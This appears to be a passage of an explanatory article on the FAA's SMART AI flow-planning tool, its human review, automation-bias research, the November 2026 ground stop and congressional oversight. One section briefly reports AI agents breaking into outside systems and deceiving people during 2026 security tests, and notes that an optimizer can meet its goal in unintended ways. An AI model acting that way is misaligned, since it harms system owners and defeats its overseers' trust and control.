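SMART gives no instructions to pilots. Shepardson reported that, according to the Transportation Department, the tool does not actively manage airplanes in the sky. Its recommendations go through specialists in Washington, the command center and local managers, who can reject them. Controllers then keep aircraft apart with the same radar, radios and rules as before. If SMART proposed sending a line of flights through a thunderstorm, all of these people would have to miss the mistake before the flights were sent that way, and pilots would still ask to go around the storm.

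Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has consistently said that AI will not replace controllers. In April he told CBS News that the answer to whether it would was "hell no", according to Travel Tomorrow. Five days before the launch, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (Ryan, 2026) reported his promise that AI would enter the airspace gradually and under human oversight. Duffy also has a serious point in calling SMART "dumb AI", because a tool with one narrow job is easier to test and to switch off than one that can do almost anything.

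His promise that controllers will keep the job of keeping aircraft apart is also easy to believe, given the state of the technology. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operation anywhere automates controllers' decisions, after more than five decades of research. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, which is not yet in use and relies on rules of thumb instead of the latest AI.

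The best argument for SMART is that planners already make mistakes without it. They rely on forecasts that are sometimes wrong, and poor flow management contributed to the 2025 collision. Officials expect SMART to reduce controllers' workload by sorting out schedules before departure, according to Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. If it spots an overloaded stretch of airspace an hour before the old software would, it makes flying safer, and a pause would remove that benefit. This argument depends on SMART's forecasts being better than the existing ones, which the FAA has not publicly shown.

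### Why planning errors usually cost time first

A planning error happens early, which leaves time for other people and software to catch it. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the FAA, describes two warning systems that en route controllers use. Conflict Probe uses flight plans, speeds and headings to predict up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft will come too close. Conflict Alert uses only current speed and heading, and makes the aircraft's labels flash on the controller's screen two to three minutes ahead. Airliners also carry collision avoidance equipment.

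| Safeguard or tool | How far ahead it looks | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Hours or more | Planners and local managers |
| Conflict Probe | Up to 20 minutes | Controllers |
| Conflict Alert | Two to three minutes | Controllers |
| Cockpit collision avoidance | Less than a minute | Pilots |

Air traffic planning has a good deal of margin for error, but Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's warning that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error" is fair for the last few minutes before a collision.

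The risk also depends on the direction of the planning error. If SMART forecasts too little capacity, planners hold flights on the ground unnecessarily, which costs passengers time but poses almost no danger. If it forecasts too much, too many airplanes arrive at once. Controllers can slow them down, put them in holding patterns or refuse to take more from the next facility, all of which cause delay. Safety suffers only when those measures run out or take up too much of a controller's attention. A tool that always forecasts slightly too much capacity will therefore look better on delay, but its errors will be the kind that overloads controllers.

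The FAA is not entirely consistent about the line between planning and separation. It says in its fact sheet that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, then adds, "SMART helps them do that." If planning helps controllers separate aircraft, planning done badly can make that job harder.

### How a reroute could overload a sector

En route centers divide their airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team handles each. Suppose a sector has a rating of 18 aircraft, which planners treat as a warning level and not as a hard limit. They expect 15 aircraft at 6 p.m. A storm blocks a route farther south, and SMART recommends moving five flights into the sector:

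15 + 5 = 20 aircraft, or two more than the rating

Software with the right figures should not recommend this, because the arithmetic is simple. But suppose the rating is normally 22, with two controllers sharing the work, and one of them has gone home sick. If the staffing data reaching SMART is out of date, the tool will still calculate that there is room for seven more aircraft, so adding five will appear to be well within the limit.

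Twenty aircraft is only 11% more than 18, but a controller also has to watch how the aircraft move relative to each other. The number of possible pairs among *n* aircraft is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

which gives 105 pairs for 15 aircraft, 153 for 18 and 190 for 20. The last two aircraft add 24% more pairs. Most pairs are far apart or at different altitudes, so the formula exaggerates the extra work. Still, it helps explain why a few more aircraft can be harder to handle than the count suggests.

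The local manager may know about the sick controller and reject the reroute. If the manager misses it, a supervisor may notice the traffic building at 5:30 and split the sector in two, if another controller is free. Otherwise the center can ask its neighbors to space the flights out or hold some of them. The five flights arrive late, and nobody is in danger.

More has to go wrong before the situation becomes unsafe. Perhaps no spare controller is available, the storm has spread into the airspace where aircraft would normally hold, and pilots keep calling to ask for a way around it. The controller answers some of them late and does not notice two airplanes closing on each other. Conflict Alert should catch this, and if it does not, the equipment in the cockpits should.

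A chain of events this long is unlikely on any given evening. But busy staff may turn to riskier workarounds before the chain is complete, as the Reagan National controller did on the night of the 2025 collision.

A planner using an old staffing list could make the same mistake without AI. SMART's mistakes could be more widespread, because one faulty data stream may affect many sectors at once. This matters more now that the tool covers all 22 en route centers, as Ryan reported in November.

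### When people stop checking

In the example, the specialists in Washington could not easily have known about the sick controller. The local manager was best placed to catch the error. Having several reviewers helps only if each does some checking, and people tend to check less when they believe somebody else already has.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of SMART's recommendations in a month would overload a sector:

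| How staff review them | Specialists catch | Local managers catch | Bad plans that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 80% | 50% | 2 |
| Managers rely on the specialists | 80% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Both rely on SMART | 40% | 10% | 10.8 |

A human approves every recommendation in all three rows, so the government's assurance holds in each, but more than five times as many bad plans go ahead in the last row as in the first.

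Staff might also lose skills. Planners learn where traffic backs up in part by working out plans themselves, so those who mostly approve SMART's plans get less practice, and new planners may never get much. This is probably a small problem after a few weeks, while experienced staff still have the old flow management software. It could be a bigger one after several years, when FMDS has replaced that software and many planners have learned the job with SMART. Regular practice without the tool would help, as would a written backup procedure that staff have tried.

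An outage would matter more by then too. If SMART failed, controllers would still have their radar and radios, unlike in the August equipment failure at the Minneapolis center. Planners would go back to older tools and probably delay more flights as a precaution. The FAA can also stop departures, as it did nationwide on 13 November for other reasons. These measures would be expensive but fairly safe.

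The danger would be greater if the FAA had used better forecasts to reduce its safety margins. Planners who once left four places free in an 18-aircraft sector might leave only one after months of accurate forecasts. If SMART then failed during a storm, the airplanes already in the air would be following plans with little room for surprises. The FAA lists "maximizing existing airspace capacity" among the tool's benefits, along with room for new airlines and cargo operators. That's a legitimate use of better forecasts, but the agency can't use the same spare capacity both to allow more flights and to reduce controllers' workload.

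### What research on automation bias has found

Automation bias can lead a planner to accept a bad reroute that SMART recommends (an error of commission) or to miss an overloaded sector because SMART did not flag it (an error of omission). The FAA's assurance that people review every recommendation addresses only the first kind of error, because in the second there is no recommendation to review.

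In the October letter, the lawmakers cited a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The two psychologists analyzed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. They found both in experts and beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Teams also showed the bias, so adding a second reviewer would not fully prevent it.

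The lawmakers wrote that people over-rely on automation "particularly under overworked conditions." Parasuraman and Manzey tied complacency to workload, finding it when other tasks competed for people's attention. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, so the lawmakers' summary is reasonable, if a little loose. The background review in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes conflicting results from later research on time pressure and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

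The 2010 findings weaken both sides' arguments. Duffy can't prevent automation bias by telling staff that they are in charge. Training would not prevent it either, according to the review the lawmakers cited, although they complained that they knew of no efforts to train staff.

#### Experiments with controllers

The most relevant experiments are in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005). Experienced, fully qualified controllers worked with and without a decision aid that warned them of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close. They did so in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better with it and with less mental effort. In the second it was imperfect, and controllers were better at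 detecting one particular conflict without it.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but that their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. Missed conflicts may have done more harm than false alarms, though the evidence for this was weak. Controllers with the imperfect aid also felt more confident that they could manage without it, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong even though their performance still suffered.

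An imperfect aid can still be better than none. Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies to estimate how accurate an aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. They estimated that it has to be correct 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Because the interval is so wide, 65% would be a poor pass mark for any real system, but the result suggests that a tool doesn't have to be almost perfect to be useful.

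They also found that the answer for Conflict Probe depended on how they counted. It cleared the threshold when they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and fell short when they gave it no such credit. The same would happen with SMART. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sector-hours are overloaded, and the tool flags 15 of them along with 15 quiet hours. It is right about 980 of the 1,000 hours:

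(15 + 965) ÷ 1,000 = 98%

If the 965 quiet hours that it correctly ignored do not count, the figure is much lower:

15 ÷ (15 + 15 + 5) = 43%

Both figures correctly describe the same tool, so if the FAA publishes an accuracy figure for SMART, it will need to explain which hours it counted.

#### Newer studies of AI advice

Recent work is more encouraging about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. The four that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field. FAA planners are experts working on their own traffic, so results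 from online workers probably overstate the planners' bias.

People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification and then received AI advice, which sometimes contradicted them. One group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the other at 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. For SMART, ignoring good advice would usually waste a chance to save time, but it could also mean dismissing a correct warning that a sector was about to overload. The study did not test errors of omission, so it offers little evidence about overloads that SMART fails to flag.

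Small details of the software may affect how often people catch errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI if correcting them took extra effort or if they liked AI. If accepting SMART's recommendations takes one click and rejecting them takes a phone call and a written explanation, tired staff will probably accept more of them. The FAA could make the two choices equally easy, or require a short reason for both.

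Two studies suggest how air traffic controllers can use an imperfect tool well. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that British controllers already work safely with tools that are not fully dependable, because they know when each tool is likely to be wrong and have workarounds ready. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers constantly judge whether they can rely on colleagues, institutions and equipment. Its recommendations include protecting controllers' expertise, training them on an AI tool's strengths and limits, and monitoring the tool continuously.

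This is a better argument for training than the research on automation bias. Even if training can't stop people from relying on a tool, it can teach them when the tool tends to fail. Staff who heard about SMART only days before its launch could not have known that.

### Do the findings apply to flow planning?

None of these experiments tested traffic management specialists using a tool like SMART. Metzger and Parasuraman studied separation, as did Rovira and Parasuraman, and Conflict Probe is also a separation tool. The British research is about controllers, and the remaining studies come from medicine and other fields. Applying any of this work to flow planning takes some guesswork.

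Planners have some advantages over controllers. They usually have minutes or hours to consider a recommendation, while a controller looking at two converging airplanes has much less time. Planners can also ask colleagues about a recommendation and change their minds later.

Other differences make a planner's job harder. Controllers in a separation experiment can work out from the radar screen whether two aircraft will come too close, but no planner can do the same with 200 data streams. Planners also get poor feedback. A controller finds out within minutes whether a predicted conflict was real, but if SMART predicts an overload and planners move five flights to prevent it, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The planners may have prevented a dangerous overload or delayed 700 passengers unnecessarily. This makes it hard for them to learn when SMART is wrong, and British controllers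 rely on that kind of knowledge.

FAA planners very likely show some automation bias, though it may well be mild. The FAA could measure it in a simulator by occasionally giving planners recommendations with deliberate errors and counting how many errors they catch. The test could also include some overloads that SMART does not flag. It would take a few days and a few dozen volunteers, and would involve no real flights.

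### Could SMART hallucinate?

In the audit request of 13 October, Democrats on the House Transportation Committee warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). People usually say a language model "hallucinates" when it makes something up and presents it as fact, such as a court case that never happened. A language model might invent a closed runway in the same way.

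A forecasting model that only outputs numbers can't hallucinate a runway closure, but it can be badly wrong, which in practice could do as much harm. Suppose its training data include hardly any evenings with both dense fog and a closed runway at a particular airport. On such an evening, it might forecast 28 landings an hour when the airport can manage 16. The forecast would look as precise as any other, and a planner who trusted it would send too many flights.

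Engineers have better ways to catch this kind of error, though. They can compare every past forecast with what happened, reject numbers above an airport's known maximum, and have the software warn users when conditions are unlike its training data. Free text is harder to check because a sentence can be wrong in so many ways.

The committee Democrats' warning would therefore fit SMART well only if part of SMART uses a language model, and no published description shows that it does. The FAA could settle the question by saying whether it does. In the same passage, the Democrats made a stronger point, that SMART might interfere with the decisions of experienced controllers. The experiments with imperfect aids give that concern some support for the task of separating aircraft, but not for planning traffic.

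AI does not automatically make aviation software unsafe. Bianco points out in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the FAA has already approved a collision avoidance system whose logic came partly from a computer. In an emergency, its commands take priority over a controller's, a far more dangerous job than planning. This example is a good reply to the lawmakers' concern about "any AI-enabled system" in air traffic control, but it is a poor argument for launching SMART quickly, because engineers spent years testing the collision avoidance logic before airlines relied on it.

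### What carries over from AI security incidents

The October letter also cites recent incidents, and in 2026 general-purpose AI agents did break into outside computer systems and deceive people during security tests. Those agents could write code, use the internet and carry out long plans without a person approving each step. According to the FAA, SMART only advises people, and a tool that can't send messages or change flight plans can't do what those agents did. This would change if the FAA later let SMART send new departure times to airlines automatically.

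One lesson from the incidents does apply here: software can meet the goal its developers set in a way they did not intend. An optimizer set to minimize delay may fill every sector to its rated capacity, because its score gives no credit for spare capacity. This requires no intelligence or bad intent. The developer can prevent it by giving spare capacity a value in the calculation, and outsiders could check for this if the FAA published what SMART optimizes.

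The other concern is an attack on SMART from outside. Someone who altered the weather or staffing data reaching the tool could cause bad recommendations without touching its software. AI agents that are good at breaking into computers make such attacks easier to attempt. The older planning systems face this threat too, and controllers would still separate the aircraft, so delays are again the most likely result. In their question about testing, the lawmakers asked about degraded data and outages but not about deliberate attacks. They could have asked for SMART's security authorization, which the FAA has required for an In-Service Decision.

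## Did the FAA pause SMART?

The FAA did not pause SMART. On 10 November 2026, a month after the October letter, it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50.

| Date (2026) | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 0 | The FAA starts using SMART around Washington |
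| 9 October | 18 | Lawmakers ask for a pause |
| 19 October | 28 | Their deadline for answers |
| 10 November | 50 | The FAA extends SMART nationwide |
| 13 November | 53 | A network failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| 24 November | 64 | 24 House Democrats question the expansion |
| 30 November | 70 | Their deadline for answers |
| 20 December | 90 | End of the 90-day evaluation, counted from launch |

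### Had the FAA promised to wait?

The evidence that the FAA made a promise is fairly good but second-hand. The October letter and Raw Story's report of a remark by FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford both place the 90 days before any wider rollout, but neither quotes a written plan. Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's press release instead placed the expansion within the 90 days, and if that was the plan, the FAA followed it.

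The agency could also argue that the 90 days began before the launch. A background trial that started by 12 August would have run for 90 days by 10 November. But the lawmakers tied the evaluation to the 21 September rollout, and Bedford's reported remark fits that later start better. The FAA most likely either changed its plan or never considered the 90 days binding.

The FAA expanded SMART early, which cut the Washington-only trial short by 40 days and left analysts no airports without the tool to compare with Washington. It could instead have added the centers in four groups, three weeks apart and in random order. All 22 would have had SMART within nine weeks, and analysts could have compared centers with and without it until the last group joined.

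The expansion may have been more gradual than it sounds. Ryan and Pope both wrote that the FAA "is expanding" SMART, but neither said how many recommendations each center would receive. Managers in Seattle or Miami may have seen their first recommendation that day or weeks later. If SMART involves only a handful of flights a day, the immediate risk is small, wherever those flights are.

### Did the FAA answer the October letter?

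The FAA does not appear to have answered the lawmakers' questions publicly, either by 19 October or later. Four days after the letter, the agency told a newspaper that it was still testing SMART and training staff, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on television that controllers would stay in charge. Bedford had talked to Representative Beyer about SMART before the letter. When the FAA announced the expansion on 10 November, it again did not address the questions about testing and training, as both Ryan and Pope noted.

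The FAA may have replied privately. However, on 24 November, Democrats led by the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FAA wrote that they had not received "any substantive information" proving that the agency had properly validated SMART before the expansion. The FAA could still have sent a reply with little in it, but probably not a signed safety assessment or a table of forecast errors.

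On the eve of the expansion, the Washington Examiner reported that the House had postponed a hearing with Bedford, who had last appeared before Congress in September (Giaritelli, 2026, *Air traffic controllers dealt another blow as Bedford escapes oversight*). The postponement meant that Bedford did not have to explain the expansion to the House beforehand, though nothing suggests that SMART was the reason for the delay.

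### What the reported savings amount to

The FAA published its first results with the expansion. Ryan reported that, by the agency's count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes in seven weeks, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

A reroute usually makes a flight longer, but these saved time, probably because of how the FAA handles storms. It closes airspace in "large, rectangular boxes," according to the agency's fact sheet, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, as ABC News reported in *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). If SMART shows planners such a gap, or shows that a storm has moved on, they can send a flight through airspace that it would otherwise have flown around. At eight nautical miles a minute, ten minutes is a detour of about 80 nautical miles, which is plausible for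 a large storm.

The totals are simple to work out:

180 flights × 10 minutes = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours

180 flights × 80 gallons = 14,400 gallons

180 flights ÷ 50 days = 3.6 flights a day

SMART helped reroute about 3.6 flights a day. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 800 daily takeoffs and landings airlines made at Reagan National alone in 2024, and including Dulles and Baltimore/Washington would make the share smaller. American controllers guide more than 80,000 flights a day, so SMART helped reroute roughly one in 22,000 nationwide, but that comparison is unfair because the tool officially covered only those three airports.

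The FAA expanded SMART after very little use. The small number of rerouted flights is not a sign of failure, because the agency had deliberately started in a limited mode. To help even 1% of the country's flights, planners would have to reroute about 800 a day with SMART, more than 200 times the daily rate in the first seven weeks.

#### A flight from Tampa to Dallas

The FAA's best example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that arrived 42 minutes sooner because of SMART's recommendations, ABC News reported. Neither city is near Washington, and the direct route between them runs along the Gulf Coast.

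If that flight was one of the 180, the FAA was using SMART well outside the Washington area before it announced the expansion. The phrase "Washington area" may partly refer to the SMART center in Washington where the specialists work. That reading would also fit the plan FAA adviser Steve Fulton described in June, which limited the tool by altitude, not by airport. In that case, the lawmakers were wrong about the scope of the trial, through no fault of their own, and the 180 flights came from a much larger pool of traffic. The other possibility is that the Tampa flight took place after 10 November and the FAA added it to the results later.

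The FAA could clear this up by listing the 180 flights with their dates and routes. The list would fit on a few pages.

#### What the savings leave out

These figures don't show how much SMART improved on what planners already did. Planners were rerouting flights around weather long before September, using the older flow management software, and the FAA says only that SMART "helped" with these 180 flights. Some might have received the same route anyway, perhaps a little later. A fair test would record what planners intended to do before they saw each recommendation.

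How the FAA calculated the ten minutes also matters, because the time a flight would have taken on a route it didn't fly can only be estimated. Suppose SMART forecasts 150 minutes for the original route and the flight takes 135 on the new one. The saving appears to be 15 minutes, but if the original route would have taken 140, the true saving is five. A tool that overestimates flight times on the original routes will therefore seem to save more time than it does.

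The average covers only the flights that planners rerouted, although moving one flight can delay others. If each of the 180 reroutes had cost two other flights three minutes each, the net saving would be

1,800 − (180 × 2 × 3) = 720 minutes

or 12 hours instead of 30. Those three minutes are invented. The real effect could be zero, or even positive if the reroutes relieved crowded airspace.

The FAA did not report how many recommendations its staff rejected, according to Ryan, Pope and ABC News. The 180 could be nearly all of SMART's suggestions, or only a small share if most were bad.

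Finally, time and fuel are not measures of safety, and even 180 flights without a problem would be weak evidence that the tool is safe enough for nationwide use. If the chance of a problem on each flight is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 180 flights is (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.7%. The FAA could therefore be 95% confident only that problems occur on fewer than about one flight in 60.

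The results are still mildly encouraging. FAA staff were able to turn SMART's output into real route changes, and by the agency's own estimate those changes helped. That would have been a good reason to continue the Washington trial.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. Instability began spreading across 17 of the 22 en route centers at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time that Friday (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Duffy said that evening that radar data and communication with airplanes had become inconsistent. Ryan reported that controllers never completely lost radar data or communication. The FAA's published questions and answers, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, described the stop as a precaution.

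The order lasted from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m., or 4 hours and 21 minutes. Reports of a nearly five-hour stop seem to count from the first signs of trouble. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order began and kept flying, though at least 827 flights had diverted to other airports by 7:05 p.m. The FAA made exceptions for medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement.

The disruption lasted much longer than the order because crews and airplanes were in the wrong places. It affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026) reports that airlines canceled nearly 10,000 flights, but puts the number of passengers only in the hundreds of thousands, so the two passenger estimates probably cover different groups.

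#### What failed

Officials first blamed overloaded switches and routers, the devices that direct data through a network. The next day, Duffy narrowed the cause to a faulty router during routine maintenance, according to *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026).

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, gave the fullest account on 30 November. It said that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the problem worse. The resulting "flooding" of messages overwhelmed the network. On an overloaded network, data such as radar positions arrives late or not at all, even if every radar is working. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change and says it has taken steps to prevent a repeat.

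Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made another device in the network, denied that its equipment was at fault. It said the device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that HPE had not made the router that needs new software, Burke reported. *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (Chappell, 2026) reports that on 1 December Bedford told the House more bluntly that a contractor had accidentally caused the failure while trying to solve a network problem.

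These accounts disagree about blame more than about what happened. All of them describe a failure of the telecommunications network during work on it.

#### Why the FAA ruled out SMART

Duffy ruled out SMART within hours. He said there was "no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened" because the tool makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that run controllers' radar displays at approach facilities and en route centers. The FAA later said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no sign of interference by AI. Air Space Intelligence, the developer, denied that SMART, its other products or its "integration with FAA and ATC" had played any part.

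Duffy was almost certainly right, but his argument was weaker than he made it sound. The failure was in the network that carries the data, not in STARS or ERAM. A program can overload a network by requesting or sending too much data, even if it never touches a controller's screen, and SMART draws on about 200 data streams. The FAA has not said publicly whether any of them use the network that failed. Investigators were still looking for the cause when Duffy spoke that evening, so the evidence did not yet support his claim of "no possible way."

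The later account from L3Harris is much better evidence. The company identified a specific fault and a recent physical change that made it worse, and neither involves SMART. It also had a strong incentive to blame someone else's new software if it could, but it described a problem in the network it runs itself.

The ground stop is still a good argument for introducing SMART, like any new system, a few sites at a time, because components can pass their own tests and still fail together. L3Harris said the incompatibility had escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification." The ground stop is also an argument for modernization, since Bedford says the old network needs replacing, and the failure grounded far more people than any delay to SMART would have.

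The FAA may also have learned something useful about SMART that weekend. Its staff could check whether the tool warned them about late or missing data while the network was failing, a question raised in the October letter. Afterward, thousands of canceled flights needed new departure times, and rescheduling canceled flights was the first job the agency had planned for SMART. A report on how SMART performed would be more informative than the average saving on 180 flights.

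### The November letter

On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote to the FAA about the expansion. Rick Larsen of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the House Transportation Committee, led the group (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). He had also led the audit request in October. The lawmakers criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system," according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

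They wanted to know what data the FAA had used to validate SMART. This question is narrower than the October questions about testing, and harder to answer with a general assurance. A good answer would compare months of past forecasts with the traffic that followed. It would have to cover the whole country, since a model that predicts traffic well around Washington may do badly with mountain winds near Denver or winter storms in Minneapolis. The 180 flights would not be a good answer, because most validation should come before staff act on a tool's advice.

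The lawmakers also asked what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART had a fault or an outage. The FAA can easily answer part of this, since controllers would keep separating aircraft and planners could return to the older software. Flights already following a SMART plan are a harder problem because they could now be anywhere in the country.

The Democrats also cited the ground stop, but it is weak evidence against SMART because the FAA had ruled out the tool as a cause. Their better argument was that the agency's "opacity and inconsistency" could further damage public trust in aviation. The FAA had let people believe that a 90-day trial would come first, then expanded SMART without publicly explaining why 50 days were enough.

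Neither Ryan nor The Jerusalem Post reported that the group repeated the October request for a pause. By then a pause would have been a bigger step, because planners might have been using SMART at facilities across the country. It should still have been manageable if they could return to the older software.

#### Reports of retaliation

In the most serious passage of their request, the lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about how quickly it was deploying SMART.

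Coverage of the letter does not name the employees, describe the alleged retaliation, or identify who first reported it, and the lawmakers wrote only that retaliation may have happened. This evidence does not establish whether it did. An investigator would need to know when each employee complained, whether the managers involved knew of the complaint, and what happened to the employee afterward. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, so a proven case would be a legal problem for the FAA as well as a political one.

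The allegation deserves an investigation because the case for SMART depends heavily on planners and local managers to catch and report bad recommendations. If they believe that criticism will hurt their careers, they may accept plans they doubt or keep quiet about ones that went wrong, and the FAA's figures would then overstate how well the tool works. The "too political" reply to Potomac TRACON's 2023 request gives employees some reason to doubt that their superiors want to hear bad news, though it was not retaliation.

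#### The deadline and the December hearings

The lawmakers asked for a reply by Monday 30 November, which left the FAA three working days because of Thanksgiving. That was too little time to prepare new analysis, but the agency should already have had its validation data before it expanded the tool.

The FAA declined to comment to reporters and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers. That response may never become public, so the lack of a published one does not show that the agency missed the deadline.

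Bedford testified before the House aviation subcommittee the next day. He was the only scheduled witness, and the hearing was officially about the progress of the FAA's new air traffic control system, according to the House Transportation Committee's *FAA Administrator to Testify at Aviation Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). The ground stop drew much of the attention. The network failure had stranded passengers across the country and had become more urgent for Congress than a planning tool that had rerouted 180 flights. A Senate panel scheduled its own hearing for 2 December, titled "Preventing the Next Ground Stop," Hanson reported.

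If the FAA still counts the evaluation period from the September launch, the period ends on 20 December, two weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

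## What can Congress do to force a pause?

Congress can force the FAA to pause SMART only by passing a law, which needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. It can also demand records and question officials in public, which might lead the FAA to pause the tool voluntarily. The lawmakers who requested the pause in October 2026 had few of these powers because their party was in the minority, but Democrats gain most of them in January 2027.

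### What a letter can achieve

The FAA had no legal duty to answer the October letter or obey it. According to the Justice Department, only a house of Congress, its committees and subcommittees, or their chairs can conduct oversight of the executive branch. Other members, including ranking members (the senior minority-party members on each committee), may ask for information, but they can't subpoena it, and the agency decides whether to reply.

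The Justice Department is part of the executive branch, which benefits from a narrow reading of Congress's powers. But the lawmakers never claimed they could order a pause. They were all Democrats in a Republican-controlled Congress, so none chaired a committee.

A letter can still put pressure on an agency. Representative Beyer publicly criticized SMART on launch day and had spoken with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford within two weeks, as Graham reported. The October letter had less visible effect, since the FAA expanded SMART a month later without publicly answering the letter.

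The request also created a dated public record, so the FAA can't say that nobody asked about the 90-day evaluation before it expanded the tool. The Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez published the questions, and a committee chair could use them at a hearing. The chair could ask Bedford who approved the launch date, and he would have to answer or decline in public.

### Earlier questions about AI at the FAA

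Members of Congress had asked the FAA about AI before SMART became public. In the summer of 2025, twelve senators, including Mark Warner and Tim Kaine of Virginia, wrote to Bedford about staff cuts, according to *Senators push Federal Aviation Administration for answers on staff reductions* (Barnabi, 2025). They were worried that the agency had eliminated analysts who look for safety risks, while its officials suggested that it was using AI to study safety data. The senators asked the FAA to tell them by 11 August 2025 which AI tools it used, whether it had enough staff who knew them, and how it protected the data.

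That AI searched records of past flights for signs of danger, while SMART recommends changes to future flights. The senators said investigators had found more than 15,000 times in recent years when aircraft came close to each other at Reagan National, a trend they said the FAA should have noticed. Good software might have helped the agency notice it, but people would still have needed to act on the warning.

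Both letters raise the concern that the FAA would adopt AI without enough trained people to check it. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland signed both. In 2025, however, the senators asked only for information, not for the FAA to stop using anything.

### The audit request

On 13 October, four days after the October letter, 23 Democrats on the House Transportation Committee, most of its Democratic members, asked the GAO to review SMART. Rick Larsen, the committee's ranking member, and André Carson of Indiana, the ranking member of its aviation subcommittee, led the request, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement. Johnsson reported that the Democrats addressed their request to Orice Brown, the acting head of the GAO.

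They asked the GAO to do three things, according to Wilkinson:

- investigate the FAA's safety risk management for SMART and related platforms
- identify the measurable standards that the FAA uses to evaluate performance
- assess the FAA's strategy for developing and deploying the tool

The third item includes how the FAA planned to introduce SMART to workers in control towers and airline operations centers, Johnsson reported. Airlines had complained before the launch that they did not know what the tool would require of them, so auditors would have reason to interview them as well as FAA staff.

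This request is better designed than the October letter because the committee Democrats asked a body with its own investigators to examine the evidence and did not make the audit depend on a pause. The drawback is that an audit takes time.

#### Has the GAO accepted?

Neither the GAO nor the Democrats appear to have announced whether the GAO accepted the request. The GAO generally tells members its decision within 10 business days, which would have been by 27 October. It also discloses the source and scope of its ongoing work to anyone who asks, including reporters, so a phone call could probably establish whether it accepted.

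The GAO probably accepted Larsen's request. It gives first priority to work that Congress or a committee has mandated, second to requests from congressional and committee leaders, and third to requests from other members. Ranking members count as committee leaders, so Larsen's request has the same priority as one from the Republican chair. In MuckRock's *Agency Voice*, a 2017 interview, GAO staff said they generally take on requests from committees that oversee the subject. The GAO can decline if it has a backlog or if another auditor is already looking into the matter.

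#### How long would a review take?

A GAO review typically takes at least several months, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. The request first waits until staff are free, which can take a few months or longer. Designing the audit then takes about three months, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. After the audit, the audited agency has between 7 and 30 days to comment on a draft, and the report usually comes out about two weeks after that.

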